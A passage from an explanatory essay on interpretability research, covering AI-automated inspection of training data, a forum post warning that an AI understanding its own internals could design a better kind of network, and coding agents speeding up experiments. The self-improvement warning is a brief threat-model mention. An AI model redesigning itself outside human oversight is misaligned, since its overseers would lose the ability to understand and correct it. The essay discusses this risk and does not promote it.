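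The argument changes if AI systems do the inspecting. Goodfire imagines a language model that monitors what a model would learn from each training example and uses written principles to decide what to keep. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, another forum post, warns of a much more powerful version, an AI that understands its own internals well enough to design a better kind of network. That advance would be comparable to the move from recurrent networks to transformers.

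In the cases so far, understanding a model's internals has never been enough by itself. Every explanation needed new training runs to test it, and some, like the storage explanation for registers, turned out to be partly wrong. AI agents could speed up this testing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Agents could set up and run a search like Qiu and colleagues' comparison of gates without inspecting any activations, although someone would still have to pay for the computing.
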